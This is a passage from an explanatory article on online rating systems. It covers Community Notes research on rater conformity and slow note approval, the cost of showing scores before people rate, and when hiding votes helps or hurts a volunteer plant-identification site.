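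In *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues found signs of such guessing. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the change, and among 1,202 people active before and after it, the correlation between viewpoint and rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53. They read this as strategic conformity. That is plausible but hard to prove, because Community Notes opened to the wider public only weeks later and people's measured viewpoints depend on who else is rating. They propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are predictable after allowing for their viewpoint and leniency, whether or not they agree with the majority. On past data this predicted ratings better than X's algorithm did, but past data can't show how raters would respond to the new incentive.

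The demand for broad agreement makes Community Notes slow. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) examined 529,847 notes and found that about a third were rated well enough but had too few ratings. Of the older notes in this group, 44% received no more ratings from established contributors after their first day. Delay matters because misleading posts spread quickly. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which notes attached within 12 hours cut reposts by about 50%, while those attached after about 48 hours cut them by less than 10%.

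### When a visible score helps

Sites collect ratings so that people can use them. A traveller choosing between two homes needs to see the average, and a site that hid it to protect future ratings would be failing its readers. A site can show the score to readers and hide it from raters if they are different people, but on most sites the same people do both at different times.

Honest raters can also learn from a score. Someone who knows little about wine will probably judge a bottle's quality better after seeing what 50 others thought. This becomes a problem when the site averages these judgements as if they were independent.

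Suppose ten equally reliable people judge a wine in turn, and each reports the average of his own opinion and all the earlier ones. This is the best estimate each can give. But the first person's opinion is part of all ten reports and the tenth person's is part of only one, so if the site averages the reports, the first opinion counts for 29% of the result and the last for 1%. The result is about as reliable as an average from six independent people. The tenth report alone would be better, since it gives all ten opinions equal weight.

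The case for showing scores is therefore strong for readers and people who want to form their own view, but weak for people whose ratings will count towards the average. Storing each person's private rating before showing them the score keeps most of the benefit of visible scores. Seeing the score can also be a reward for rating, since curiosity about a hidden review led Airbnb users to submit their own reviews sooner.

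### Easy and hard items on one site

Hiding scores helps more with some items than others. Suppose volunteers on a website check whether plant photographs are labelled correctly. A sunflower is easy to recognise, while two similar grasses are hard to tell apart. If votes are hidden, 21 volunteers vote separately and the majority decides. If votes are visible, suppose the volunteers reason like perfect players of the urn game and start an information cascade as soon as one answer is two votes ahead.

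| Item | Each volunteer is right | Majority right, votes hidden | Majority right, votes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | nearly 100% | 99.7% |
| Hard | 70% | 97% | 84% |
| Very hard | 55% | 68% | 60% |
| Misleading | 45% | 32% | 40% |

Real people copy less than this, so the true differences would be smaller, but the pattern is still useful. Hiding votes matters most for items that volunteers can usually judge but not with certainty. It hardly matters for sunflowers, and it helps less on very hard items because volunteers know little about them to begin with.

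The site doesn't know beforehand which items are hard, but it can find out by hiding the first five votes on every item and checking whether they agree. All five will agree on about 77% of the easy items and only 17% of the hard ones. The site can then show the votes on items where all five agree and keep votes on the others hidden until each item has 21. Confidence ratings would also help to sort the items, as long as volunteers give them before seeing any votes.

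Hiding votes does harm on misleading items, because independent votes produce the common wrong answer more reliably than a cascade does. Collecting more hidden votes makes a wrong majority even more likely. These items won't always look difficult, since a strong misconception can easily produce five identical answers. To catch some of them, the site could ask volunteers to predict the vote on a random sample of items, including those on which the first five votes agreed, and send an item to a botanist if a minority answer gets more votes than predicted.
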